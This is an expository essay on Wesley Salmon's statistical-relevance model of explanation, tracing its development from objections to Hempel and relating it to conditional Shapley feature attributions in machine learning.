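# Salmon's statistical-relevance model of explanation and conditional Shapley attributions

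## Why Hempel's account of explanation failed, and what a feature attribution claims

The statistical-relevance model, which the American philosopher Wesley Salmon put forward in 1971, holds that to explain an event is to assemble the factors that make a difference to its probability. Salmon later came to think that such statistics are only evidence for an explanation, which itself has to cite causes. His change of mind is relevant to conditional Shapley values, a common way to explain a machine-learning model's output by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. Like Salmon's model, they use averages over the cases that share some known property.

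Salmon built his model from objections to the philosopher Carl Hempel's earlier model, which had received little published criticism in its first ten years.

### Explanation as a reason to expect

A crystal of rock salt turns a Bunsen flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow. The general statement about sodium salts and the particular one about the crystal together imply that the flame turns yellow. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took this to be the basic pattern of explanation in science. On their account, an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the explanandum, the fact or event that needs explaining. Hempel called the pattern deductive-nomological; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

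Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The conclusion must follow from the premises. The premises must include at least one general law, and the conclusion must not follow without it. The premises must also be testable by observation, and they must be true.

The law matters because, according to Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), particular facts have explanatory relevance only by virtue of laws. The essay gives the example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. If Harry Smith sits on the board, it follows that he is bald, but nobody would accept this as the reason for his baldness, because the generalisation is accidental. Hempel admitted that he could not find a satisfactory general test for telling laws from accidental generalisations.

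On Hempel's view, the argument shows that the event "was to be expected". Anyone who had put the same premises together in time could have predicted it. Everyday explanations rarely look like this, and Hempel and Oppenheim's answer was that they are incomplete arguments. When people say that a car overturned "because" a tyre blew out at speed, they leave out the laws and most of the conditions.

Many laws have exceptions, so Hempel needed a second form of explanation. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, separated deductive from inductive explanation, and he developed the inductive form further in 1965. His standard example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin cures a very large share of such infections, but not all. The premises therefore make Jones's recovery highly probable without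 guaranteeing it, and Hempel accepted this as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that if the probability of recovery after penicillin were low, Hempel could not explain Jones's recovery by the drug, even though Jones took it and recovered.

### Conditional probability and expectation

The inductive form rests on conditional probability. P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, meaning the long-run share of A cases that are also B. If 1,000 patients with the infection take penicillin and 950 recover quickly (invented figures), the estimate of P(quick recovery | infection and penicillin) is 0.95. The class after the bar is called the reference class. Salmon wrote the same quantity as P(A,B) in his early papers, and Hempel wrote it as p(B,A). The bar is now standard, and Salmon later adopted it.

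An expectation is the long-run average of a number, and a conditional expectation, E[X | A], is the average of X over the cases that are A. If X is 1 for a patient who recovers quickly and 0 for one who does not, the average of X among treated patients is the share who recover quickly. A conditional probability is therefore a special case of a conditional expectation, so we can compare Salmon's account, which uses the probabilities of events, with machine-learning methods, which use the average outputs of models.

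Adding a condition to a conditional probability can change its value sharply. Suppose that Jones's infection came from a strain that resists penicillin. Then P(quick recovery | infection, penicillin and resistant strain) is close to 0, although P(quick recovery | infection and penicillin) is still 0.95. Deduction does not have this problem, since if all sodium salts turn the flame yellow, so do all sodium salts in blue jars. Hempel responded with a requirement of maximal specificity. The law in an inductive explanation must concern a class so specific that no other known fact about the case would change the probability, leaving aside facts that already include the outcome.

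### Vitamin C, hexed salt and the man on the pill

Salmon attacked the inductive model at a meeting in 1963, with a case that copies Hempel's almost word for word. John Jones catches a cold, takes vitamin C and recovers within a week. Under the inductive model, the explanation is that he took the vitamin and nearly everyone who treats a cold with it recovers in that time.

The vitamin C argument meets Hempel's conditions. Its premises are true, and they make recovery highly probable. The generalisation about colds has the same standing as the one about penicillin, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Salmon showed in *Statistical Explanation* that the requirement of maximal specificity doesn't exclude the argument either, because it only rules out cases where some class narrower than the people who took vitamin C has a different recovery rate, and none does. The class is instead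 too narrow, since almost all colds clear up within a week whatever the patient takes, and Salmon understood from controlled tests that vitamin C did not change the recovery rate.

Salmon at first thought that only inductive explanations had this weakness. Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who commented on his paper, showed him otherwise with a counterexample. The supposed explanation of why a sample of table salt dissolves in water is that someone cast a dissolving spell on it, and all table salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. The conclusion follows deductively from these premises, which can be true even if the spell does nothing, because all table salt dissolves in water. The generalisation is also hard to dismiss as an accident like the one about the school board, because if anyone cast the spell on another spoonful of salt, it would dissolve too.

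Salmon's favourite case was John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills for a year. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so Jones avoids pregnancy. Again, the argument is valid, it uses its general premise, and its claims are testable.

In each of these cases the listener already had good grounds to expect the event, and the supposed explanation added nothing to them. P(recovery | colds and vitamin C) equals P(recovery | colds). Table salt dissolves with probability 1 with or without the spell, and a man avoids pregnancy with probability 1 whether or not he takes the pill. Salmon defined a factor C as statistically relevant to B within a reference class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). By this definition, vitamin C, the spell and the pills are all irrelevant.

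Statistical relevance depends on the reference class. Birth control pills are irrelevant to pregnancy among men but relevant among women. Salmon remarked that if a husband eats his wife's pills, they might well help to explain *her* pregnancy. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), a paper on explainable AI that draws on Salmon, reports his later verdict on the husband, which is that among males the pills are explanatorily irrelevant while being male is relevant. Any theory of relevance has to settle which class to start from and when to stop dividing it. Salmon's answer was the homogeneous partition, a division of the class that no further relevant factor can refine.

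### How much the counterexamples prove

Hempel had said in 1965 that expectability is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, so a bad argument that meets this condition need not count against his account. Salmon answered that the 1948 paper had offered a full definition, which the salt and pill examples satisfy. In any case, he argued, so many bad explanations share the same fault that a new condition is needed to exclude them.

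Salmon conceded that Hempel could have added a relevance requirement. If the law has to concern the *largest* maximally specific class, and one further flaw in the wording is repaired, the vitamin C explanation is ruled out, because the class of all colds is larger and also maximally specific. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, his later history of the debate, Salmon also granted that technical devices can block the deductive counterexamples. But he objected that such fixes keep Hempel's central idea, that explaining an event means giving grounds to expect it. If that idea were right, the vitamin C story would be a decent explanation with a minor flaw. It is no explanation at all, because the facts that explain an event have to make a difference to it.

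The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a medical example of the opposite problem. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, strikes only people whose syphilis went untreated, but only about a quarter of them develop it. Untreated syphilis therefore never makes paresis probable in Hempel's sense, though doctors cite it as the explanation. Salmon's account allows this explanation because the infection raises the probability of paresis far above that in the general population. Hempel refused to call it an explanation, replying that by the same reasoning one could explain a man's winning the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket.

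The reply has some force. Buying a ticket does raise the chance of winning, so Salmon's test counts it as relevant, but it sounds weak as an answer to why this man won. The hexed salt example makes it very hard to deny Salmon's claim that high probability is not enough for an explanation. His other claim, that an explanation doesn't need high probability, is less secure because it depends on how much we require of an explanation when chance plays a part.

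### What it means to credit a feature

A bank's loan model is a function that takes facts about an applicant, called features, and returns a number, such as an estimate of the probability that the applicant will default. Training fits the function to records of past loans, and the result may combine hundreds of features in ways that no loan officer could follow. A feature attribution divides the model's output for one input among that input's features.

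Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the model's average output over all applicants is 10 per cent, and that its output for one applicant, Ana, is 35 per cent. An attribution might divide the 25-point gap into 18 points for her debts, plus 10 for a missed payment, minus 3 for her long employment. Methods calculate these shares differently. One of the best known, SHAP, uses the Shapley formula, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint effort.

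Hempel's deductive model could explain Ana's score with little trouble, if a bank's formula counts as a law, because 35 per cent follows with certainty from the whole function and all her data. But that argument may also contain her customer number, which the function multiplies by zero, and it doesn't show that her debts counted for more than her job. Anyone who asks for an attribution can already derive the score and wants to know which facts were relevant to it, and by how much. Salmon also found relevance missing from Hempel's model. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) already compares explainable AI with the history that leads from Hempel to Salmon.

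Salmon thought an explanatory question always has the form "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" and its answer the form "Because it is also a C", where C must be statistically relevant to B within A. Feature attributions can be put in the same form. Why does Ana, who is an applicant, also have a score of 35? Because she is also heavily in debt. The average over all applicants takes the place of Salmon's reference class, and the attribution measures how far each feature moves the output from that average.

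But "because of her debts" can mean that the model would have returned a lower number if the bank had entered smaller debts and changed nothing else. It can also mean that applicants with debts like Ana's get higher scores on average, whatever else is true of them. Many people also take it to mean that debt is a sign that a borrower will default.

This last reading goes furthest beyond the model, and there is reason to distrust it. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a widespread belief among developers and users that a feature with a large share of the credit must be informative for the task. The paper traces how one well-known case fed that belief. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an attribution map for a model that told horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and then that the watermark was correlated with one of the two classes. Together, the findings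 made a persuasive story about what such maps can reveal. The paper concludes, as its full title states, that feature salience, not informativeness for the task, drives these explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that feature attribution can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks whose settings are still random. The title refers to a similar error in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the time identified regions of its brain as predicting social emotions. An untrained network still computes its output from its inputs, so the shares may correctly describe that calculation. But they cannot show that the network has learned anything about horses or loans, and their plausibility is no evidence that it has.

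Even if we set aside the claim about the world, the other two meanings can give different answers. Suppose the bank's model uses income but not postcode. Poorer applicants are concentrated in other postcodes, so the average score in Ana's postcode is higher than the overall average. Her postcode is therefore relevant to her score in Salmon's sense, and a method based on conditional expectations can give it credit, even though changing the postcode on her form would not change her score. Does credit that comes from a correlation explain the output? Salmon faced the same question about events, and in 1971 he answered that statistical relevance could be enough by itself to explain an event, provided the reference class was divided in the right way.

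## How the statistical-relevance model explains a single event

Salmon's account of how to divide a reference class grew out of an older problem about probability. If a probability is a long-run share of cases, as Salmon held, a single event doesn't have one. John Smith, for example, will either be alive in ten years or he won't. Insurers still give people like Smith a probability of survival, and anyone who explains a single event statistically has to do something similar.

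### Choosing a class for one event

Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher of science on whose work Salmon drew most heavily, assigned a single event to a reference class and transferred the probability in that class to the event. Salmon called the transferred number a weight, to distinguish it from a probability in the strict sense.

Any event belongs to many classes, however. Suppose there are two urns. The left one holds only red balls, the right one holds red, white and blue balls in equal numbers, and someone is about to draw from the right one. This draw belongs to the class of draws from the right urn, which gives it a weight of 1/3 for red. It also belongs to a series of draws that alternate between the urns, which gives it a weight of 2/3.

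Reichenbach recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". He knew that narrowness and reliability conflict, because a narrower class leaves fewer cases to count. He thought that practical considerations often determine which class to use, and that talk of the probability of a single event is a kind of fiction.

Salmon chose the reference class for an event by statistical relevance instead of narrowness. To estimate John Smith's chance of surviving ten years, we use his age, sex, occupation and health, but not his eye colour or licence plate number. Forty-two-year-old steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer have a different survival rate from forty-two-year-old steeplejacks in general, so we should narrow the class to those with the cancer. The blue-eyed ones among them presumably survive at the same rate as the rest, so we should not narrow the class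 by eye colour.

This led Salmon to the idea of a homogeneous class, which no one can divide in a way that changes the probability of the outcome. The definition has to limit the permitted divisions, because otherwise we could always sort the draws from an urn into red and not red, and no class with mixed outcomes would be homogeneous. Salmon took the limit from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined a place selection as a way of picking members from a series without using the outcome itself. "Every draw made with the left hand" is a place selection, and so is "every draw that follows a red one". "Every draw of a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" is not, because we have to see the result before we can apply it. In 1971 Salmon called a class A homogeneous for an outcome B if no place selection within A is relevant to B.

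Salmon's reference-class rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that contains the event. We start with a broad class and narrow it only where doing so changes the probability. Salmon admitted that the rule doesn't always give a single answer. He imagined a faulty urn in which red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered ones, with no further pattern in either series. The second draw is both prime-numbered and even-numbered, and the rule gives no reason to choose one class over the other.

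The rule also forbids irrelevant divisions, for two reasons. If we divide patients by eye colour when eye colour makes no difference, we have fewer cases for estimating each rate and gain nothing. An irrelevant division can also leave the rest of the class more mixed than before. If we separate hexed table salt from all other substances, the unhexed salt, which always dissolves, stays in the same class as sand and gold, which do not dissolve.

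### The form of an explanation

The question "Why is this x, which is an A, also a B?" fixes the class A from which an explanation starts. The probability of B in A is what Salmon called the prior weight of the event. Salmon's full answer to the question has three parts:

- a homogeneous partition of A, which divides it into cells C1, C2, ..., Cn that no relevant factor can divide again;
- the probability of B in each cell, so that P(B | A and C1) = p1, P(B | A and C2) = p2, and so on, with no two of these numbers equal;
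- a statement of which cell x belongs to.

The probability in that cell is the posterior weight of the event.

John Jones's streptococcus infection again serves as the example, this time with invented figures. Half of all patients take penicillin. Those who take it against an ordinary strain recover quickly with probability 0.96, and everyone else, including those with a resistant strain, does so with probability 0.05. The prior weight of a quick recovery is then about 0.5. Treatment and strain type give four combinations, but Salmon's partition has only two cells because three of the combinations have the same probability of quick recovery. The explanation of Jones's recovery consists of the two probabilities and the fact that he took penicillin against an ordinary strain.

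The definition rules out irrelevant divisions by requiring that no two cells share a probability. This requirement also puts a patient whose penicillin failed against a resistant strain in the same cell as a patient who took none, though a doctor would explain their slow recoveries differently.

Salmon required every cell to be homogeneous, not only the one that contains the event. Suppose we ask why a sample of some unspecified substance dissolved in water, and the answer is that it was table salt. The class of salt samples is homogeneous, since they all dissolve. The class of everything else is not, because it contains sand and wood, which never dissolve, and sugar and baking soda, which always do. Many people find this answer rather thin, and Salmon suggested that part of the reason is that the remaining class is not homogeneous. The requirement also means that the same partition can serve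 for any member of A, whichever cell it falls into.

Hempel's deductive explanations are a limiting case of the statistical-relevance model. If every member of a cell is a B, the probability of B in that cell is 1 and no further division can change it, so Salmon saw no need for a separate theory of explanation by universal laws.

### The degree of inhomogeneity

The partition replaces one number, the overall probability p, with a different number for each cell. Salmon used the size of the change to measure how mixed the original class was. For each member of A, he took the difference between p and the probability in its cell, and squared it so that positive and negative differences would not cancel. The average of these squares over the whole class is the variance of the cell probabilities, which statisticians write as σ². In terms of the cells,

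σ² = P(C1 | A) × (p1 − p)² + ... + P(Cn | A) × (pn − p)²

The degree of inhomogeneity of A with respect to B is 4σ². Salmon multiplied by 4 so that the scale would run from 0 to 1.

He illustrated the top of the scale with a game in which someone tosses a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin equally often, in an irregular order. The overall probability of heads is 1/2, but it is 1 for the two-headed coin and 0 for the two-tailed coin. The difference from 1/2 is therefore 1/2 on every toss, so the variance is 1/4 and the degree of inhomogeneity, which is four times the variance, is 1. A player who knows only the overall probability can say nothing useful about the next toss, while a player who knows which coin is in use can predict it with certainty. An ordinary fair coin also has a probability of heads of 1/2, but its degree of inhomogeneity is 0 if we treat its tosses as a homogeneous class.

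When every cell has probability 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall probability, so the highest possible degree for a given p is 4p(1 − p). This ceiling equals 1 only if p is 1/2. For a rare outcome it is close to 0, so a low degree doesn't show that the partition left out anything important. Comparing the degree with the ceiling shows how far the partition has succeeded.

### Explaining events that remain improbable

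On Salmon's account, for example, untreated syphilis explains paresis without making it probable. The infection divides the general population into two cells: people with untreated syphilis, among whom paresis is uncommon, and everyone else, among whom it never occurs. Salmon's medical source reported that 28 in 100 people with untreated latent syphilis developed serious late outcomes, including paresis, and that nobody could predict which people would.

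If one person in a hundred had untreated latent syphilis (an invented figure) and a quarter of them developed paresis, the population's degree of inhomogeneity would be only about 0.0025. The maximum for a disease this rare would be about 0.01, so the infection would account for about a quarter of the maximum.

Untreated syphilis is also a necessary condition of paresis. Hempel's models have trouble with necessary conditions because such conditions do not make an event certain or even likely. Salmon could accept some necessary conditions as explanatory and reject others. For example, being born is a necessary condition for a boy to become a delinquent, but it does not explain his delinquency, because it is true of all boys and so does not divide them into groups.

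Most readers will suspect that the paresis explanation is unfinished, because further research might find some feature that all the patients who develop paresis share and the others lack. Salmon agreed that experience with medicine supports this suspicion, so he turned to physics for a case where it doesn't apply. Suppose one atom decays during a given minute in an alloy of uranium 238 and stable lead. We can explain the decay by saying that the atom was uranium, even though uranium 238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years and the chance that a given atom decays in a given minute is about 3 in 10 million billion. According to the best theory Salmon knew, nothing distinguishes beforehand the uranium atoms that will decay from those that won't.

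Salmon argued that counting attempts doesn't rescue the requirement that an explanation make its event highly probable. A double six is unlikely on one throw of two dice, but the chance of at least one in 25 throws is slightly over a half. An alpha particle inside a uranium nucleus strikes the barrier around it about 10²¹ times a second, with a chance of about 1 in 10³⁸ of escaping each time, so it is almost certain to escape eventually. According to Salmon, this explains why such events happen now and then, but not why the particle escaped on this attempt rather than some other.

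In these examples the explanation raises the probability of the event. Salmon dropped that requirement with an example involving two biased pennies. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the other lands tails 90 per cent of the time, and a toss of a fair third penny determines which one is used. The overall probability of heads is 1/2. Partitioning the tosses by which penny was used gives two cells, where the probability of heads is 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and a degree of inhomogeneity of 0.64. When a toss comes up heads, the weight of that result rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the penny was biased towards heads and falls to 0.1 if it was biased towards tails.

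Salmon held that a fall in weight explains the result as well as a rise does. Improbable things happen with a certain frequency, and when one happens, the correct explanation is that it was improbable and happened anyway. He then added a fair penny to the game, so that the probability of heads in the three cells is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. When the fair penny lands heads, the weight is 0.5 both before and after the explanation, yet Salmon still claimed we have learned why, because we now know which of the three kinds of toss it was.

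Many people will find the penny's bias toward tails a strange reason for it to land heads. The same facts would explain tails at least as well, so they cannot explain why the penny landed one way and not the other. Salmon's model allows this whenever the cell probability lies between 0 and 1, and someone who thinks an explanation has to settle that question will reject the model here. By that standard, though, nothing can explain the decay of a uranium atom. The philosopher D. H. Mellor takes a middle position, which Salmon discusses in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a later part of his history of the debate. Mellor held that chance events can be explained, and that the explanation gets better as the probability gets higher. He thought of a high probability as partial necessity. Salmon replied that measuring partial necessity requires us to assign probabilities to statements before we have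 any evidence, and that there are infinitely many ways to do so and no reason to prefer one over another.

### Why an explanation is not an argument

The penny's bias towards tails gives no reason to expect heads, so if Salmon's example is an explanation, then explanations are not arguments, contrary to what Hempel thought. Salmon also drew support for this conclusion from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic.

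If we could infer a conclusion whenever its probability passed some threshold, we would contradict ourselves. For any threshold below 1, a fair lottery with enough tickets gives each ticket a probability of losing that passes it. We could then infer of each ticket that it will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, although a fair lottery must have a winner. Carnap's solution was to drop the inference and instead assign each hypothesis a probability, which we use to decide how to bet or act. Salmon thought we need inductive inference to establish the statistical laws themselves, but he agreed with Carnap about single events, so he saw no need for an explanation to end in the conclusion that the event occurred.

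Hempel's threshold also causes trouble when we combine events. Suppose an explanation must give its event a probability of at least 0.9, and two independent events each have a probability of 0.92. Hempel's model can explain either event, but it can't explain why both occurred, since the probability of both is only about 0.85. Salmon's model avoids this problem because it has no threshold.

According to Salmon, an explanation provides a complete guide to what we should have expected. Once we have the partition and the cell probabilities, we know how to bet on any member of A and at what odds, and we know every factor that makes a difference. "What more could one ask of an explanation?" he wrote. The model preserves a link between explanation and prediction, which Hempel had also wanted. The facts that explain an event are the best basis for predicting whether it would happen, even if the best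 prediction would have been that it wouldn't.

Salmon's later history credits Alberto Coffa with stating most clearly how Salmon's model differs from Hempel's. For Hempel, the probability in a statistical explanation measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion, and a higher probability is better. In Salmon's model, the probability is a feature of the world, and an explanation only has to state it correctly. The philosopher Peter Railton found the same division within Hempel's own theory, which required an event both to fall under laws and to be expectable. The decay of an atom meets only the first requirement, because it obeys a known statistical law but is improbable. Railton thought Hempel was wrong to keep the second requirement instead of the first.

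### Objective, epistemic and practical homogeneity

If an explanation only has to get the probabilities right, it depends heavily on what counts as a homogeneous class. Salmon distinguished true homogeneity from two substitutes. A class is objectively homogeneous if there is no way, even in principle, to divide it relevantly. It is epistemically homogeneous if we know or suspect that a relevant division exists but don't know how to make one. Streptococcus infections were epistemically homogeneous when doctors believed that some factor determined which of them would resist penicillin but had not identified it. A class is practically homogeneous if we know which factors matter but cannot use them. For example, the speed and spin of a tossed coin probably determine how it lands, but observers cannot measure them in time.

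The 1971 definition of an explanation requires objective homogeneity. Hempel thought that a statistical explanation only makes sense relative to what we know at the time, which would leave only epistemic homogeneity. Coffa (1974) worried in *Hempel's ambiguity* that unless someone can avoid Hempel's conclusion, we may have to regard inductive explanation as a delusion. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, compared such explanations to enthymemes, arguments with a missing premise. Adding premises can strengthen an enthymeme, but once it is valid it is no longer an enthymeme. In the same way, Hempel's statistical explanations can improve without limit and never become explanations in their own right. Salmon (1977), in *Indeterminism and Epistemic Relativization*, asked whether Hempel's view also makes it unintelligible to say that some events have no determining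 cause.

Salmon therefore needed a definition of objective homogeneity that doesn't mention knowledge. The place selections of 1971 were too loose for this. For any series of coin tosses, there is a number whose binary digits are 1 wherever the coin landed heads and 0 wherever it landed tails. Nobody knows this number in advance, but if we may use it to select tosses, we will pick out exactly the heads, so no series containing both heads and tails is random. The mathematician Abraham Wald had proposed allowing only selections that we can state as rules in a given language. But a series might then be random in one language and not in another, and Hempel objected in private correspondence that Salmon's concept of homogeneity had the same defect.

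Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, accepted the objection and adopted the logician Alonzo Church's solution, which allows only selections that a computer could carry out in principle. What a computer can calculate doesn't depend on the language we speak. This rule accounts for patterns within the series but not for information outside it. Salmon imagined a magic penny that he tosses before each spin of a roulette wheel. The wheel stops on red after heads and on black after tails. The colours may form a random series, but the spins are not homogeneous, because each toss predicts the colour.

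Salmon therefore also required that, when each member of the class is paired with an event in its past, no property of those past events changes the probability of the outcome. He had to exclude some properties, however. Suppose the class consists of days in a town called Centerville, the outcome is a fatal accident, and the local paper reports each accident the next day. The issue published the day before an accident then has the property of being dated two days earlier than an issue that reports a fatal accident. The earlier issue is in the accident's past, and the property picks out the day of the accident almost perfectly, yet no one would call it a cause or even a clue. Salmon excluded such properties by requiring that the past event would still clearly have or clearly lack the property if the outcome and everything after it had never happened. If the paper had closed down on the day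 of the accident, there would have been no later issue to give the earlier one its property.

A class is objectively homogeneous, on this definition, if its outcomes are random in the mathematical sense and no legitimate selection based on earlier events changes their probability. Salmon did not claim to know that such classes exist, apart from the trivial ones in which every member has the outcome or none does. He thought the atoms of uranium 238 probably formed a nontrivial one. He wrote that most people believe one could in principle predict which patients with untreated syphilis will develop paresis, and he treated coin tosses and roulette spins as inhomogeneous.

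### Can ordinary explanations meet the standard?

So the examples that make the model attractive do not satisfy its official definition. If the speed and spin of a penny affect how it lands, then "the tosses of the penny biased towards heads" is not a homogeneous cell, and 0.9 is only an average over cells that we haven't separated. The paresis explanation has the same problem.

In *Statistical Explanation*, a paper with the same title as Salmon's, the philosopher Hugh Lehman (1972) argued that scientific explanations cannot in general satisfy the requirement of homogeneity. Lehman added that even epistemic homogeneity may be too much to ask. One reason to think so is that it still requires us to use every relevant factor we know how to use, while scientists often leave out factors they know make a small difference and still consider the explanation good.

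Salmon's 1971 paper contains an answer to the first half of Lehman's objection, which compares homogeneity with truth. Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true, although scientists can only show that they are well supported, and few philosophers thought this a reason to drop the requirement. Similarly, aiming for a homogeneous partition has a definite meaning, even though we may rarely be sure that we have found one. Salmon also said that anyone uncomfortable with the strict condition could use epistemic homogeneity instead. The strict condition is probably met in at least one case, that of uranium 238.

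These replies defend the ideal of homogeneity, but they are less help in justifying the explanations people actually give. The best defence of those is to treat homogeneity as a matter of degree. Salmon spoke of achieving a homogeneous "or more nearly homogeneous" class, and his measure gives the phrase a meaning. A partition that captures most of the variance is a good partial explanation even if it misses some small factors. Treating homogeneity this way would also answer Lehman's worry about epistemic homogeneity. The drawback is that few explanations outside physics will count as complete.

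Salmon offered the model mainly as an account of how we explain particular events, often for practical purposes. Meixner (1979) objected in *Homogeneity and Explanatory Depth* that homogeneity works against this aim when combined with screening off, Salmon's rule for discarding a factor that a better one makes irrelevant. In Meixner's view, only explanations in the deepest physical terms are left. In the penny example, if we add the speed and spin of the toss, they may settle how the penny lands, so that its bias makes no further difference. A fuller physical description may then make the speed and spin irrelevant too. The explanation would no longer include the bias, which is what a cheated player wants to hear about.

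Meixner's objection concerns the partition itself. On Salmon's definition, a partition that leaves out a relevant factor is not homogeneous, so an explanation that uses it is defective and not merely less deep. Salmon's point about laws therefore doesn't answer the objection. He said that when we use a law to explain an event, our explanation isn't incomplete just because someone could also explain the law.

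A better reply uses epistemic and practical homogeneity. The player doesn't know the speed and spin of the toss and couldn't have measured them, so "the tosses of the crooked penny" is a homogeneous class for the player's purposes. That brings back the everyday explanation, but it makes the explanation depend on what people know and can measure, a feature Salmon had objected to in Hempel's theory. It is hard to see how the 1971 model could meet his demand for objectivity and also keep most of the explanations people give in ordinary life, though some explanations may come closer to the objective standard than others.

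### Probabilities that change before the event

In his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon gave a longer version of his 1977 definition of objective homogeneity. Hanna's *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* (1986) criticized it on two levels.

Joseph Hanna's minor complaint concerned a technical condition Salmon had added to his definition of homogeneity, that the property used to select past events must itself occur at random. Hanna considered a coin that always alternates between heads and tails. The result of the previous toss predicts the next one perfectly, so it should count against homogeneity, but Salmon's definition would ignore it because it doesn't occur at random. Hanna removed the condition and showed that the rest of the definition works without it. This makes the definition simpler and closer to what Salmon wanted.

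The serious complaint is a dilemma. If the world is deterministic, the only objectively homogeneous classes are the trivial ones, with probabilities of 0 or 1. If it isn't, the probability of an event changes as the event approaches, and Salmon has to say which moment's probability to use.

Hanna illustrated this with a counter attached to radioactive material. At each of three moments it registers no decay with probability 1/4, one decay with probability 1/2, or two decays with probability 1/4, and the device explodes at the end if the total is at least four. At the start, the probability of an explosion is 11/32. (Hanna gives 5/16, but this doesn't follow from the set-up.) If the counter registers two decays at the first moment, the probability rises to 11/16. If it then registers none at the second, the probability drops to 1/4. If it registers two more at the last moment, the device explodes.

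Salmon's definition counts every earlier event that makes a difference to the outcome, and later events make more difference. The best partition therefore uses facts from just before the outcome, when it is almost settled. Hanna applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on 28 January 1986. Early that morning the probability of an explosion may have been close to 0, and seventy seconds into the flight it was close to 1. An explanation that meets Salmon's standard would be something like "flames were coming out of the booster rocket", which is true but doesn't tell the investigators what they wanted to know. A more useful explanation would have to start from an earlier moment, but Hanna saw no objective ground for picking one moment over another, so the choice would depend on our knowledge and interests.

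Hanna's remedy was to include a time in the definition. A class is homogeneous relative to a given moment if nothing that happened before that moment changes the probability of the outcome. The devices with the counter are homogeneous relative to the moment before the first reading, but not relative to moments after it. Salmon's original notion is the limiting case in which the moment is that of the event itself.

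This remedy also suggests the best reply on Salmon's behalf. A probability can depend on a time without depending on what anyone knows, just as a train's speed can. Salmon already let the question determine the class A, and he could let it determine a moment as well. "Why did a shuttle that was sound at dawn explode?" and "Why did a shuttle with a burning booster explode?" are different questions, and each could have an objective answer. Hanna would still be right that our interests determine which of them we ask. But Hempel claimed that the answer itself depends on our knowledge, and the time-indexed definition avoids that dependence.

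A fuller answer would include the whole sequence, from 11/32 to 11/16 to 1/4 and then the explosion. Salmon's schema cannot represent this sequence because it consists of a single partition and one probability for each cell.

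## Screening off, the barometer and other spurious correlations

Some facts change the probability of an event without helping to explain it. Scriven gave an example in 1959. When the reading on a house barometer suddenly drops, we can predict that a storm is likely, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. A widespread change in the atmosphere causes both the drop and the storm. In a passage that Salmon quotes, Scriven wrote that "the prediction requires only a correlation, the explanation more".

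Scriven was arguing against Hempel's view that a good prediction has the same form as an explanation and could serve as one after the event. Salmon's later history of the debate, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, pairs the barometer with the tides, which people before Newton could predict from the moon's position and phase but couldn't explain. The moon does cause the tides, and people lacked only knowledge of the connection, whereas a barometer reading doesn't cause the storm it predicts.

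The objection applies just as directly to Salmon's own model. If the reference class is the days near the house, a fall in the barometer is statistically relevant to a storm, because storms are much more common on days when the barometer falls than on other days. Dividing the days by whether the barometer falls therefore gives a more homogeneous partition, and the barometer seems to explain the storm by the model's standards.

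### How the rule removes the barometer

Salmon granted that a symptom, such as a barometer reading, has some explanatory value as long as we don't know that it is only a symptom. Once we suspect that it is, we look for the cause, which gives us a more homogeneous class. He compared three ways of dividing the days. The barometer's reading is the worst because the instrument may be faulty. The air pressure inside the house is better, but it can mislead if the building is sealed or if students have tampered with the pressure as a prank. A widespread drop in pressure is better still. Each better factor makes the previous one irrelevant.

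He took the name for this relation from Reichenbach. A factor D screens off a factor C from the outcome B within a reference class A if

P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

The equation means that C makes no difference once we know D, and the inequality means that D still makes a difference once we know C.

An invented example shows how this works. Atmospheric pressure drops on 20 per cent of days. The barometer falls on 90 per cent of those days and on 10 per cent of the others. Storms follow on 80 per cent of the days when the pressure drops and on 10 per cent of the others, and on days with the same pressure the barometer has no connection with storms. In 1,000 days we would expect the following:

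| Pressure | Barometer | Days | Storms | Share of days with storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drops | falls | 180 | 144 | 0.80 |
| drops | does not fall | 20 | 16 | 0.80 |
| does not drop | falls | 80 | 8 | 0.10 |
| does not drop | does not fall | 720 | 72 | 0.10 |

There are 240 storms, so P(storm) is 0.24. The barometer falls on 260 days, and storms follow on 152 of them, so P(storm | barometer falls) is 152/260, or about 0.585. This is an average over 180 days with a storm probability of 0.80 and 80 days with a probability of 0.10. If we know that the pressure has dropped, the probability of a storm is 0.80 whether or not the barometer falls.

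The pressure drop therefore screens off the barometer from the storm. The barometer doesn't screen off the pressure drop, because even when we already know that the barometer has fallen, learning that the pressure has dropped raises the probability of a storm from 0.585 to 0.80. Statistical relevance, however, is symmetric. The barometer's fall raises the probability of a storm from 0.24 to 0.585, and a storm raises the probability that the barometer fell from 0.26 to 0.63.

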